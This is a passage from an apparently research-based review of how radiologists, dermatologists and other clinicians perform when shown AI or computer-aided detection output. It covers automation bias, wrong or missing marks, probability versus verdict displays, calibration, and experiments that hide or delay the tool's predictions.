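Both the prevalence of cancer and the threshold contributed to this result. When the programme's radiologists first read the same mammograms in their routine work, their sensitivity was 61% and their specificity was 98%. Nobody told the study radiologists how common cancer was in the set, but Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think they gradually noticed and became more willing to recall women. Because half the women had cancer, a lower threshold for recall was appropriate.

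But a change in readiness cannot explain the whole difference. If the radiologists' suspicion followed the bell curves used earlier, moving along the original curve to a sensitivity of 81% would have left specificity at about 94%, compared with the 67% they achieved. They were not the original readers, and they had no earlier mammograms or biopsy history to help them dismiss harmless findings. This missing information and the high prevalence probably both contributed to the rise in false alarms.

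Alone, the tool had a sensitivity of 69% and a specificity of 96%. When the radiologists used it, their sensitivity then moved half of the way back towards the tool's, and their specificity about two-thirds of the way. A threshold suited to screening, where fewer than one woman in a hundred has cancer, was too strict for this set. In ordinary screening, the same threshold might have raised recall, since the tool's sensitivity was higher than the original readers' 61%.

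In the individual readings, the radiologists withdrew a suspicion 168 times and added one only 6 times. About two-thirds of these withdrawals were correct, but in the other third the finding was cancer. The radiologists had given almost all the withdrawn findings a 3 on their own five-point scale. They rarely withdrew a finding they had scored 4 or 5, or one with three or more suspicious signs.

The researchers distinguish this shift from a second kind of automation bias, in which a reader relies too much on the tool and makes more errors of every kind. The shift reduces one kind of error but increases the other, so the shift may help readers if the tool's threshold is suitable. The researchers cannot separate either effect from the effect of practice, because the session with the tool always came second.

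*Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* (2003) tested detection software with 19 radiologists. They read film mammograms from 120 women, 31 with cancer that had surfaced between screening rounds and 89 without cancer. The software marked the cancer in 16 of the 31, but it also marked the mammograms of 73 of the 89 healthy women. When they used the software, all 19 radiologists recalled more healthy women, and 17 found more cancers.

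The table gives sensitivity and then specificity for the three experiments.

| Experiment | Tool alone | Readers without it | Readers with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small strokes, Jeong and colleagues | 94%, 50% | 75%, 89% | 91%, 84% |
| Mammograms, *Comparison of standard and double reading* | 52%, 18% | 32%, 83% | 42%, 76% |
| Mammograms, Al-Bazzaz and colleagues | 69%, 96% | 81%, 67% | 75%, 86% |

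Readers' sensitivity and specificity moved towards the tool's in all three experiments, but not by equal amounts. With the two tools that flagged too much, readers' sensitivity rose at least half of the way to the tool's, while their specificity fell only about a tenth of the way. With the stricter tool, their sensitivity fell half of the way to the tool's. Readers may therefore be better at rejecting a false flag than at keeping a correct suspicion about something the tool has not flagged. If so, a low threshold is safer where readers have time to check every flag. However, three experiments on different images are weak evidence for a general rule, and other researchers have found readers much easier to mislead.

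### What wrong flags do

In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A sham AI system suggested a category for each mammogram. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct ratings when the suggestion was right | Correct ratings when it was wrong |
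|---|---|---|
| 11 inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| 11 moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| 5 very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

The very experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). When the suggested category was wrong, they resisted it better than the others but still chose the wrong category more than half the time. When the suggestion was too high, the inexperienced readers shifted furthest towards it.

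These figures compare readings made with right and wrong suggestions, not readings made with and without the tool, so they cannot show how many of the errors the tool caused. The measure is also strict, because a radiologist who chooses category 5 instead of 4 counts as wrong although both categories call for a biopsy. Sánchez (2026), in the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, adds that a system in clinical use would make far fewer than 12 errors in 40 cases. The experiment shows that wrong advice can influence even experts, but its percentages are a poor guide to the harm in a screening programme.

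In *Can incorrect artificial intelligence (AI) results impact radiologists* (Bernstein, Atalay and colleagues, 2023), six radiologists looked at 90 chest X-rays, half of them showing lung cancer, and decided whether each patient needed a CT scan. They did this four times, at least a month apart, the first time without a tool. In the other three sessions, a sham system labelled each X-ray "normal" or "abnormal", wrongly labelling 4 cancers normal and 8 healthy patients abnormal. The researchers left out one radiologist who had seen through the cover story.

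They also varied what they told the radiologists about the record. In one session they said the tool's results would stay in the patient's file, and in another they said they would delete the results. In the last session they said the results would stay in the file and a box would show where the suspected cancer was. The table covers only the 12 cases with wrong labels.

| Session | Cancers missed when the tool wrongly said "normal" | False alarms when it wrongly said "abnormal" |
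|---|---|---|
| No tool | 2.7% | 51.4% |
| Results kept | 33.0% | 86.0% |
| Results deleted | 26.7% | 80.5% |
| Results kept, with a box | 20.7% | 80.5% |

Wrong labels increased both kinds of error in every session. The effect of keeping the results is much less certain. The difference in false alarms was statistically significant, but it was only 5.5 percentage points, or about two judgments out of 40. The difference in missed cancers was not significant and was based on 20 judgments per session. Bernstein and colleagues suggest that radiologists are reluctant to disagree with a tool when the disagreement will be on file. The radiologists faced no real legal risk in the experiment, so this reluctance could be stronger in practice. The box seemed to reduce missed cancers, perhaps because it saved effort on the marked images, but the session with the box always came last, so practice may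 explain some of the improvement.

Experience made a clearer difference in a German study of aneurysms, which are bulges in an artery that can burst. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms*, Kim, Schramm and colleagues (2025) gave nine readers 20 brain scans, with and without the output of a commercial program. On ten of the scans, the program marked at least one place where there was no aneurysm. Without the program, the three inexperienced readers were certain that there was no aneurysm in 19 of their 30 ratings of the falsely marked places. With the false marks, they were certain in only 7. The three most experienced readers were certain in 19 of 30 with and without the marks.

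The false marks also led the inexperienced readers to recommend more follow-up MRI scans, for 21 of the 30 false findings compared with 9 when they had no marks. But relying on the program also helped them find aneurysms, raising their sensitivity from 69% to 100%, while their specificity fell from 81% to 66%. The more experienced readers were already finding nearly all the aneurysms, and the program did little for them except save time.

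In ordinary practice there would be many more false flags for each correct one, because about 2% of people have an aneurysm. At the average accuracy that Kim and colleagues cite for such programs, only about one flag in ten would be correct. Two of the radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a flag for legal reasons even if they doubted it.

A wrong estimate can also affect how a reader manages a patient even when the reader's diagnosis is correct. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* (2026) describes an experiment in which trainee radiologists saw wrong estimates of breast cancer risk. In 19.4% of the cases where they chose the correct BI-RADS category, they changed the patient's management to follow the wrong estimate. Researchers who record only the diagnosis would miss these errors.

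Warnings only partly protect readers from incorrect marks. In the laboratory experiments of *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* (2023), a mild warning about the software's errors did little. A strong warning, which told people not to use the marks, reduced both misses and false alarms when the marks were wrong. When cancer was rarer, it reduced only false alarms. In all the experiments, people still made more errors with wrong marks than they should have. Sánchez describes a similar problem with language models. In a trial of 44 physicians who had all completed 20 hours of AI training, those who received advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it cannot show whether the training reduced the harm.

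Sánchez also cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or a human expert, so some of this effect may have little to do with machines.

### Cancers in unmarked areas

The sham labels in the chest X-ray pilot applied to the whole image. Many tools instead mark particular places, which may lead a reader to neglect the rest of the image. Zheng and colleagues tested for this effect in *Soft-copy mammographic readings with different computer-assisted detection cuing environments* (2001). Seven radiologists read 209 mammogram images under five conditions. One condition had no marks, and the other four combined a sensitivity of 90% or 50% with an average of 0.5 or 2 false marks per image.

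The software's most accurate marks, with 90% sensitivity and 0.5 false marks per image, improved the radiologists' performance. As the marks became less accurate, performance fell. False marks mattered more for detecting masses, and missing marks mattered more for detecting clusters of calcium specks. With less accurate marks, the radiologists also missed more of the abnormalities in unmarked areas, although a rational reader who knew that the software marked only half of the abnormalities would search those areas harder.

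One possible explanation is that marks narrow the reader's search. Drew, Cunningham and Wolfe (2012), in *When and Why Might a Computer-aided Detection (CAD) System Interfere with Visual Search?*, tracked the gaze of 47 people without medical training as they searched noisy images for a target. Some of them saw marks on 75% of the targets. In both of the team's experiments, people who saw marks looked at less of the image than people who didn't. They missed more of the unmarked targets in only one of the two, so a narrower search does not always lead to more misses.

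Radiologists show the same tendency. Patient Care Online's *mammograms meaning radiologists reign over computer* describes an experiment by Taplin and colleagues with 341 mammograms. When the software left a visible abnormality unmarked, radiologists were less likely to recommend further tests than when they read the image without the software. They had presumably seen some of these abnormalities but decided against further tests because the software had not marked them, which is a different error from not looking. In the British comparison described earlier, readers also found fewer of the cancers on unmarked mammograms when they had the software.

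Recent experiments with newer tools have found the same effect. Sánchez reports a study in which ten British breast-screening readers judged 60 examinations with and without AI marks. On the cancers that the AI missed, their median sensitivity fell from 71% without the marks to 39% with them. The study was small, and the researchers deliberately included many AI errors, but missed cancers also rose in the chest X-ray pilot. The readers in both studies were qualified professionals, so experience may not protect against missing marks as it did against false aneurysm marks. Kim and colleagues did not test missing marks. Many of their readers assumed that the company had tuned the program for high sensitivity and worried little about what it might miss.

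Evidence that marks narrow the search is less consistent. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* (Matsumoto, Kikuchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a mammography study by Gommers and colleagues in which readers with AI support looked at less of the breast but were more accurate. In the paper's own pilot, three radiologists read 180 chest X-rays with and without simulated boxes. On X-rays with a correct box, they found the marked spot sooner and then kept looking. They took 4.9 seconds longer, and their gaze covered 10.5 percentage points more of the lungs.

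The averages hide large differences among the three radiologists. On 12 X-rays where the box was missing, one radiologist found 8 of the abnormalities without the tool and only 2 with it. The other two found more with the tool, going from 7 to 8 and from 5 to 7. The first radiologist agreed with the boxes in 95% of all cases, compared with 71% and 77% for the others, and looked at the smallest share of the lungs with or without boxes.

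### Readers who overrule the tool

Some readers trust the tool too little. In the 2012 experiment by Nishikawa, Schmidt and Linver, radiologists ignored more than two-thirds of the software's correct marks on cancers. Other radiologists had missed these cancers in clinical practice, so they were presumably hard to recognise even when marked.

A newer French experiment found the same automation neglect and a healthy scepticism. Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, had four radiologists act as second readers for 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. For each woman, the second reader saw marks made by either a commercial program or another radiologist, then made the final decision. The researchers randomised both the source of the marks and whether the second reader knew it. One author works for the company that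 makes the program.

The team had set the program's threshold to match the average sensitivity of the radiologists who read first, but its specificity was much lower.

| First reader | First reader alone | Final decision |
|---|---|---|
| Program | 83.6%, 71.5% | 85.2%, 79.5% |
| Radiologist | 84.3%, 84.5% | 90.7%, 83.6% |

The second readers removed many of the program's false alarms. When the first reading was wrong, their odds of reaching the right answer were about twice as high if it came from the program as if it came from a colleague. They corrected 19.1% of errors when they knew the source of the first reading and 13.6% when they did not.

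The second readers were better at correcting the program's errors than a colleague's, but they also dismissed 13 of the program's correct marks on cancers and none of a colleague's. Those dismissals account for roughly half of the cancers they missed after the program had read first. The final decisions were therefore worse on both measures when the program read first.

Some of the program's errors may have been easier to spot. The second readers rejected 63% of its marks on large, harmless calcium deposits but only 21% of its marks on harmless masses. The statistical comparison accounted for whether the first reading was wrong, but not for how obvious the error was.

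How readers are introduced to a tool may also affect how much they trust it. Dratsch's radiologists began with ten correct suggestions and Kim's readers with five correct examples, and both groups tended to accept wrong advice. The French readers began with a summary of the program's accuracy and common failures. They challenged wrong advice but also rejected some correct advice. No experiment here directly compared the two kinds of introduction, and the studies differ in many other ways.

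Readers in an enriched experiment can recall far more women than readers in ordinary screening do. After adjustment to a population in which 0.6% have cancer, the French readers' recall rate was 20.8% when the program read first and 16.8% when a radiologist did. England's screening programme recalls about 4% of women.

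## Reader experiments that show a probability instead of a verdict

Most of the tools in those experiments gave readers a verdict as a mark, a label or a category. Unlike a score, a verdict hides the differences between patients on the same side of the threshold.

The doctor described earlier, who followed Bayes' rule exactly, found 74 of the 100 sick patients with setting A's flag (about 117 false alarms) and 69 with setting B's (about 155). With the tool's score and the same action threshold of 10%, she would find 80 with about 94 false alarms. No threshold for the flag would do as well. Doctors should therefore do better with a score than with a flag, provided they can use the extra information.

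### Graded marks in the laboratory

Researchers have compared the two displays directly, using coloured dots instead of patients. In three experiments, people without medical training looked at six clusters of dots, chose the one most likely to be a target and rated how sure they were. Dots in a target were redder on average. A simulated detection program used separate evidence about each cluster, which was as strong as the visible colours and independent of them. The program either ringed only the clusters whose evidence exceeded a threshold or ringed all six, with each ring's colour showing the strength of the evidence.

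In the first experiment, the graded rings gave a larger area under the ROC curve than the yes-or-no rings, and people took no longer to answer. The second experiment tested whether yes-or-no rings could do as well as graded rings if the threshold changed. Twelve people used a conservative setting, which marked 80% of targets and 5% of other clusters, and a liberal one, which marked 95% and 20%. These are the rates of settings A and B, applied to each cluster instead of each patient. In some blocks, half of the images contained a target, and in others, one in ten did.

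On average, people did best with the graded rings at both prevalences. The advantage of the rings was statistically significant over the liberal setting but not over the conservative one (p = 0.10). Performance did not differ detectably between the two thresholds. However, when one image in ten contained a target, about one mark in five was correct at the conservative setting, compared with one in thirteen at the liberal one.

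Moving the threshold therefore did not work as well as showing the score, but twelve people are too few to rule out that a well-chosen threshold comes close. People also missed more targets when targets were rare, a familiar problem that occurred with every display, including the graded rings.

In the third experiment, the program marked only the clusters above its threshold, but the colour of each mark showed the strength of the evidence. People did better with these marks than with plain ones, and not significantly worse than with a graded mark on every cluster. A tool could therefore keep its threshold and add a score to each flag.

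The laboratory task favoured the score in one important respect. The program's evidence was independent of what people could see, so they could simply add the two together. A radiologist can't do this with a program that read the same X-ray, because their evidence is not independent.

### Scores for mammograms and skin lesions

Radiologists often see a cancer and judge it harmless, and marking its location does little to correct that error. *Using computer-aided detection in mammography as a decision support* (2010) describes a workstation designed for this problem. The workstation showed no marks until the reader clicked on a place that worried her. If the software had found something there, the screen showed its outline and a malignancy score, with a colour from yellow to red.

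Four screening radiologists and five other trained readers judged 120 mammograms, 40 of them with a cancer that the original screening had missed. At false-alarm rates below 10%, their average sensitivity rose from 25.1% without the software to 34.8% with it, and reading took about the same time. The radiologists improved less than the others, from 24.9% to 29.3%, and one of the four did worse with the software.

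The researchers also calculated a weighted average of the malignancy score each reader had given a finding without help and the software's score for the same location. This would have given the radiologists a sensitivity of 32.7%, higher than they achieved when they weighed the software's score themselves. With four radiologists, the difference may be due to chance, but it suggests that they did not use all the information the software provided.

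A later experiment compared this kind of display, in which readers click to see a score, with ordinary marks. Over the low false-alarm rates typical of screening, the readers' average area under the curve was 0.57 without help, 0.57 with marks and 0.62 with scores on request. Readers who had to click also saw fewer false marks, so the improvement may have come from either the scores or the reduction in false marks. Scores on request also cannot help a reader who never notices the cancer, because they appear only when the reader clicks.

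Skin cancer researchers tested several formats at once. Tschandl, Rinner and Kittler, with colleagues in several countries, report in *Human–computer collaboration for skin cancer recognition* (2020) on 302 people, more than half of them board-certified dermatologists. Each chose among seven diagnoses for pictures of pigmented skin lesions, first alone and then with one of four kinds of help:

- the AI model's probability for each of the seven diagnoses;
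- a single probability that the lesion was malignant;
- similar pictures with known diagnoses, which the model had retrieved;
- the share of earlier human raters who had chosen each diagnosis.

Readers' accuracy rose from 63.6% to 77.0% when they saw the AI's probability for each of seven diagnoses. It did not improve when they saw a single probability of malignancy or similar pictures. Tschandl and colleagues conclude that the output has to fit the task. A dermatologist can't tell from a probability of malignancy which of the three malignant or four benign diagnoses to choose, though it might still help her decide whether to take a biopsy.

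The result is weaker evidence for showing probabilities than it looks, because no reader saw the model's top diagnosis without them. Readers who changed their minds nearly always switched to that diagnosis, so showing it alone might have produced much of the gain. The probabilities did seem to have some influence. Readers switched more often when the model gave its top diagnosis a much higher probability than the one they had chosen, and when they kept a diagnosis that differed from the model's top one, it was usually the model's second or third.

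Seeing probabilities did not prevent readers in any experience group, including the experts, from being misled by a faulty model. When the researchers altered correct outputs so that a random wrong diagnosis had the highest probability, the median change went from a gain of 9.5 percentage points to a loss of 6.3.

Later studies of skin lesions have mostly found a benefit from various kinds of AI help. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (2026), a review, cites a meta-analysis of 12 studies in which both sensitivity and specificity improved, with the largest gains among doctors who were not dermatologists.

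### Probabilities for 227 radiologists

A large experiment found that radiologists did not benefit, on average, from seeing probabilities. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, recruited 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays of 324 patients from Stanford's health system. Most of the radiologists worked for companies that read images remotely for American hospitals, so the task resembled their ordinary work.

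The radiologists saw each X-ray alone, with the output of an AI model, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained vital signs, laboratory results and the referring doctor's notes. The model, CheXpert, dates from 2019. It uses only the image and gave a probability for each possible finding on a list. Before starting, the radiologists read about the model's accuracy, studied 50 examples of its output and had to pass a comprehension test.

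For each finding, the readers set a slider to the probability that it was present and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings, airspace opacity (a cloudy area in the lung that may be fluid, pus or blood) and any abnormality of the heart or the central part of the chest.

Most radiologists read each patient once, with the four kinds of information in random order. Another 33, from a Vietnamese hospital group, read each patient four times, once with each kind of information, with at least two weeks between readings. Another 35 read each patient without the model's output and then with it. The results were similar in all three designs.

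The CheXpert model had an area under the curve of 0.85, which was better than 78% of the radiologists. A formula that combined its output with a radiologist's probability reached 0.88. When the radiologists saw the model's probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the model's shrank by 18.3%. But their estimates came no closer to the correct answers on average, and they spent about 4% longer on each patient.

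The clinical history reduced the average error by 4.0%, so radiologists had useful information that the model lacked. This is a reason to keep them involved.

The average combines two opposite effects. Seeing the model's probability made the radiologists more accurate when that probability was close to zero, but made their own probabilities less accurate and their decisions worse when it was in the middle of the range. Too few patients had very high probabilities to say much about the effect there.

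This complicates the idea that a score is better than a flag, because the harm came from intermediate probabilities, which a flag hides. The experiment shows that experts may perform worse when given information that a perfect reasoner could use, but no radiologist saw a flag, so it does not show that a flag would have been better.

### Two mistakes in using the model's output

To find out what the radiologists were doing wrong, Agarwal and colleagues used a model of belief that the economist David Grether introduced in 1980. It adds two adjustable weights to Bayes' rule:

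log-odds reported = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI output) + d × log-odds from the radiologist's own reading

A perfect reasoner has b and d both equal to 1, and calculates the likelihood ratio after accounting for what she has already seen. If b is smaller than d, the radiologist gives the AI output too little weight compared with her own reading, which is called automation neglect. If b is larger than d, she shows automation bias.

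In the best-fitting version, the radiologists gave a weight of 0.26 to the evidence in the AI output (b) and 0.88 to their own opinion (d). Suppose that 15% of patients have the finding, a radiologist puts this patient's chance at 20%, and the AI gives 5%. If the two readings were independent, she should lower her estimate to about 7%. With the estimated weights, she lowers it only to about 18%.

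Automation neglect wastes information, but it cannot by itself explain why the output did harm. A radiologist who only underweights the output adjusts her estimate too little, but she still ends up closer to the right answer than before.

The harm comes from the second mistake, which Agarwal and colleagues call signal dependence neglect. The radiologists treated the AI output as independent of their own reading, although both came largely from the same X-ray. This can move a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose she sees a suspicious shadow and puts the chance of disease at 60%, and the model gives 30%. If the model usually gives at least 50% to X-rays that look this suspicious to her, its 30% is evidence against disease and she should lower her estimate. But 30% is twice the 15% prevalence, so on its own it counts as evidence of disease. A radiologist who ignores this overlap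 would raise her estimate instead, to about 64% with the estimated weights.

The radiologists' answers fit this account. When the model gave a probability between 20% and 60%, their average estimate rose after they saw the output, whereas a perfect reasoner's would have fallen. Statistical tests clearly favoured the version with both mistakes over versions in which radiologists allowed for the overlap.

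The table groups the assessments by how a radiologist who ignores the overlap would respond. Error is the distance between her probability and the correct answer, on a scale from 0 to 1. The average error across all assessments was about 0.22.

| Effect of ignoring the overlap | Share of assessments | Change in error after seeing the AI output |
|---|---|---|
| Right direction, no overshoot | 25.1% | −0.095 |
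| Right direction, possible overshoot | 52.4% | +0.032 |
| Wrong direction | 22.5% | +0.042 |

The three changes, weighted by their shares of the assessments, add up to almost exactly zero because a large improvement in a quarter of the assessments offset a smaller loss in the rest.

The radiologists lowered their estimates when the model's probability was near zero. The team had considered a simpler explanation, but it cannot fully explain the results, because it assumes that radiologists raise their estimates after a high AI output but refuse to lower them, perhaps for fear of being sued.

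The team inferred the two mistakes from a fitted model and did not preregister that part of the analysis. The inference also assumes that a radiologist's stated probabilities capture everything that she and the AI model both saw in the image. The fitted model predicts the direction of the changes correctly but underestimates their size, with a predicted improvement of only 0.018 in the first row of the table. The evidence that intermediate outputs cause harm is stronger because it comes from the randomised comparison.

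### Error costs and the division of work

Agarwal and colleagues also compared the radiologists' follow-up decisions with the probabilities on the slider. They estimated that the median radiologist treated a false alarm as half as bad as a miss, which corresponds to an action threshold of one in three. This estimate describes how radiologists behaved in an experiment where no patient could be harmed, so it does not measure how much harm either error does to a patient.

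The team used this estimate to work out who should read each X-ray. For each AI output, they compared three options: the AI model decides alone, a radiologist decides without seeing the output, or a radiologist decides after seeing it. They set the cost of a radiologist's reading at $10, about what they had paid, and the cost of the AI output at zero. The best option depends on the dollar cost assigned to a missed diagnosis.

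For airspace opacity, the AI model should decide almost every case if a miss is assigned a cost below $100, a figure few patients would accept. As that cost rises, radiologists take over up to 51% of cases, and they should read most of these without seeing the AI output. The policy with the fewest weighted errors would outperform radiologists working alone and save $4.90 per patient in reading time.

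Radiologists who reasoned perfectly would see the AI output in nearly every case they read. Even if a miss cost $10,000, they would leave 21% of cases to the model, because their own reading would not change the decision. The advice to have radiologists and AI work separately therefore depends on the mistakes radiologists make now, and training that corrected those mistakes would remove most of the reason for it.

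Like other simulations of deferral, this one assumes that radiologists would read the cases left to them as they did in the experiment. The policy also considers one finding at a time, while a chest X-ray may show several.

### An expert panel as the standard

Agarwal and colleagues asked five chest radiologists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, to give a probability for every finding, and counted a finding as present if the average exceeded 50%. They relied on this panel because they had no biopsies or later records to show who was ill. For many chest findings no definitive test exists, and doctors order follow-up tests mostly for patients whose X-rays already look suspicious.

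One objection is that the experiment measured agreement with experts instead of accuracy. A radiologist who spotted something that all five experts had overlooked would have counted as wrong. The harm from intermediate outputs might then be an artefact of this measure, since experts are likely to disagree on the X-rays that receive such outputs.

The team repeated the analysis using the panel's average probability without converting it to a yes or no, lowering the cut-off from 50% to 30%, replacing the panel with the other participants, and excluding every case on which the panel was unclear. The pattern of results held each time. Excluding the unclear cases best addresses the concern about borderline cases. None of these checks can detect an error that nearly all radiologists make on the same image.

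The panel also saw the clinical history, but the AI model did not. This made the comparison harder for the model. It may also have exaggerated the value of the history, because a radiologist who reads the same notes as the panel is more likely to agree with the panel.

A small Hungarian experiment shows how much the reference standard can matter. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, asked 51 high-school students to look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee X-rays, with and without an AI model. The model's help raised their accuracy from 60.4% to 65.3% when their answers were scored against the labels in the public collection that supplied the X-rays. A panel of one radiologist and two trainee radiologists then graded the same X-rays and judged 23 of the 50 indeterminate. On the other 27, the students' accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%,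 which was not significant in the main analysis.

Most of the apparent benefit had come from the indeterminate X-rays, where the model's predictions moved students towards the collection's own labels, which were the same kind of labels it had been trained on. Neither standard is clearly better, since the three panel members often disagreed before they discussed the cases. Agarwal's experiment is less exposed to overlap between the training labels and the scoring standard because the panel's judgments were not used to train CheXpert.

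### Which radiologists benefit

Yu, Moehring and colleagues (2024), in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, looked for ways to predict which doctors benefit from AI output, using data from 140 of the radiologists, covering 15 findings. The effect of the output varied a good deal from one radiologist to another. Years of experience, specialisation in chest imaging and previous use of AI tools did not predict who would benefit, so a hospital could not use these characteristics to give the output only to the doctors it helps.

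Radiologists' skill did not predict how much they benefited from the AI output either. A radiologist who happens to do badly on some patients without the output will probably do better when she reads them again, whether or not the output helps. If researchers use the same patients to measure skill and improvement, weak readers will therefore seem to gain the most. Yu and colleagues deliberately did this, and each extra point of unassisted error appeared to bring 0.36 points of benefit. The figure fell to 0.08 and was no longer distinguishable from zero when they measured skill on one set of patients and benefit on another.

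The same problem may distort one result in the main paper. Agarwal and colleagues report that the AI output helped radiologists who had been unsure and harmed those who had been confident that a finding was absent. They grouped the assessments by the radiologists' unassisted estimates and used those same estimates as the baseline for measuring change, so some of the difference may be regression to the mean. The exact figures for the three groups in the table above call for the same caution, because those groups also depend partly on unassisted estimates. The results grouped by the AI model's own output do not have this problem.

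Yu and colleagues found that radiologists benefited less when the AI output had larger errors, both overall and for half of the individual findings. The effect also varied by finding. According to the supplement to *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists*, the output increased radiologists' error by about 2.5 points on a scale of 0 to 100 for fluid in the lungs, and reduced it by about 1 point for abnormalities of the heart and central chest. This held for both experienced and inexperienced radiologists. A hospital may therefore learn more from checking which findings a tool helps with than which doctors it helps.

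These results contrast with the skin cancer experiment, where the least experienced people gained most, although the correlation between experience and gain was weak (−0.18). That group ranged from beginners to experts. The chest readers were all working radiologists, so experience could make less difference.

### How accurately readers state probabilities

A doctor can compare a probability with her action threshold only if she can reason with probabilities herself. In the chest X-ray experiment, radiologists on average gave the two main findings a probability of 23%. By the panel's standard, 16% of the patients had airspace opacity and 13% had an abnormality of the heart or central chest. The radiologists seem to have overestimated, although the comparison is rough because under the panel's yes-or-no standard, a patient with a 40% chance of having a finding counts as not having it.

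Agarwal and colleagues rescaled each radiologist's probabilities to match how often the findings were present, and the main results stayed the same. The radiologists' poor calibration therefore does not explain why the AI output failed to help. How well radiologists judge their own accuracy may still matter. Agarwal and colleagues cite an analysis by Daniel Martin of the same kind of data, in which radiologists who judged their own accuracy better gained more from AI output.

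Verbal labels may add to the confusion. The slider in the experiment had labels like those in radiologists' reports, with "very unlikely" for probabilities from 10% to 30% and "unlikely" for 30% to 50%. A patient with a 25% chance of a dangerous disease is well above an action threshold of 10%, but a doctor who reads "very unlikely" may send her home. The radiologists' implied threshold of one in three falls within the "unlikely" band, so they did not treat "unlikely" as a reason to do nothing.

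Calibration is hard to teach, but AI output may help. *Miscalibrated AI Improves Human Calibration* (2026) describes an experiment in which 300 people recruited online estimated the probability that a white blood cell was a blast, an immature cell that indicates cancer when there are too many. They judged 100 cells and learned the right answer after each, then judged 100 more and saw an AI model's output after each. They then took a final test without seeing the answers or the AI's output.

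The model was right about 94% of the cells, and everyone learned this. What differed was the display:

- One group saw the model's original probabilities, which were too cautious for such an accurate model.
- A second group saw the same probabilities after the researchers had recalibrated them, so most were close to 0% or 100%.
- A third group saw only "blast" or "non-blast".

At first, all three groups were far too confident. When they gave a cell a 90% chance of being a blast, it was a blast about two-thirds of the time. By the final test, this had risen to about 77% for the group that had seen the cautious probabilities, while the other two groups improved little or not at all. Accuracy rose by about 3 percentage points in every group, with no clear difference between them.

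The cautious display seems to have made people less certain in general without helping them recognize which cells were hard to classify. If a highly accurate model's probabilities are correct, they will show high confidence, so overconfident beginners won't see any doubt to imitate.

The experiment does not establish that hospitals should display cautious probabilities. Participants saw the model's output only after giving their own answer, and the final test measured what they did after the model was removed, so the experiment cannot show which display leads to better decisions while a tool is in use. A doctor who applies an action threshold still needs calibrated probabilities, and the paper recommends keeping them available and labelling any altered version as a teaching aid. The participants were beginners, and half the cells they saw were blasts, so trained doctors who see mostly healthy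 patients may respond differently.

### Confidence and the probability of disease

Some tools display a percentage other than the probability of disease. The Hungarian students saw a verdict on each knee with a "confidence" score. If p is the model's probability of osteoarthritis, the score was |2p − 1|, or twice the distance between p and 50%. The table shows the resulting scores, and its last column assumes that the model is well calibrated.

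| Probability of disease | Verdict shown | Confidence shown | Chance that the verdict is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | negative | 90% | 95% |
| 10% | negative | 80% | 90% |
| 30% | negative | 40% | 70% |
| 55% | positive | 10% | 55% |
| 90% | positive | 80% | 90% |

A student who saw "negative, 40%" might have thought that the knee had a 40% chance of osteoarthritis, or that the verdict had a 40% chance of being right. The correct figures were 30% and 70%, respectively. Baltay and colleagues did not test how students read the score, and they acknowledge that students may have taken a value near zero as a warning that the model was almost certainly wrong.

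*Artificial Intelligence and Its Effect on Dermatologists’ Accuracy* used the same format with specialists. Twelve dermatologists saw a verdict of melanoma or harmless mole with a confidence percentage beside it. The researchers calculated the percentage by converting the model's output for the predicted diagnosis to a scale from 0% to 100%. A high percentage could therefore mean that melanoma was either very likely or very unlikely, depending on the verdict.

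Such a display makes an action threshold hard to apply. With the Hungarian formula, a doctor who wants to act whenever the probability of disease is above 10% would have to act on every positive verdict and on every negative verdict with a confidence below 80%. Few doctors would guess that "negative, 75% confidence" is a reason to order more tests. If the screen showed the equivalent 12.5% probability of disease instead, the doctor could compare it directly with her threshold.

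## Experiments that withhold, delay or merge the tool's output

Doctors often combine a tool's output badly with their own judgment, so Agarwal and colleagues would have radiologists read most of their assigned cases without it. Less drastically, a designer can hide only the outputs likely to mislead, ask for the doctor's opinion before showing the output, or combine the two by a fixed rule.

### Hiding wrong predictions

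Simulations of deferral assume that when a tool withholds its output, doctors decide as they would have without it. In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states, about three-quarters of them physicians. They cite their 2023 randomised trial of biased models and explanations as evidence that trusting a wrong prediction can lead clinicians to a wrong diagnosis.

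The new experiment used the records of 45 patients with acute respiratory failure, a dangerous shortness of breath. Its common causes are pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), and a patient can have any combination of them. An AI model scored each cause from 0 to 100, and a score of 50 or more meant the cause was probably present. The clinicians rated how likely each cause was and chose treatments.

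Each clinician judged three patients without the model and then six with it. The researchers randomised the clinicians to see either all the scores or a version that replaced some scores with the message "the model defers to you". They used the known diagnoses to choose which 28 of the model's 135 predictions to hide, and about 90% of those 28 were wrong. The table covers only the hidden predictions.

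| | No AI | All scores shown | Wrong scores hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment withheld (false negatives) | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given (false positives) | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Correct diagnoses | 63% | 53% | 62% |
| Missed diagnoses | 39% | 44% | 46% |
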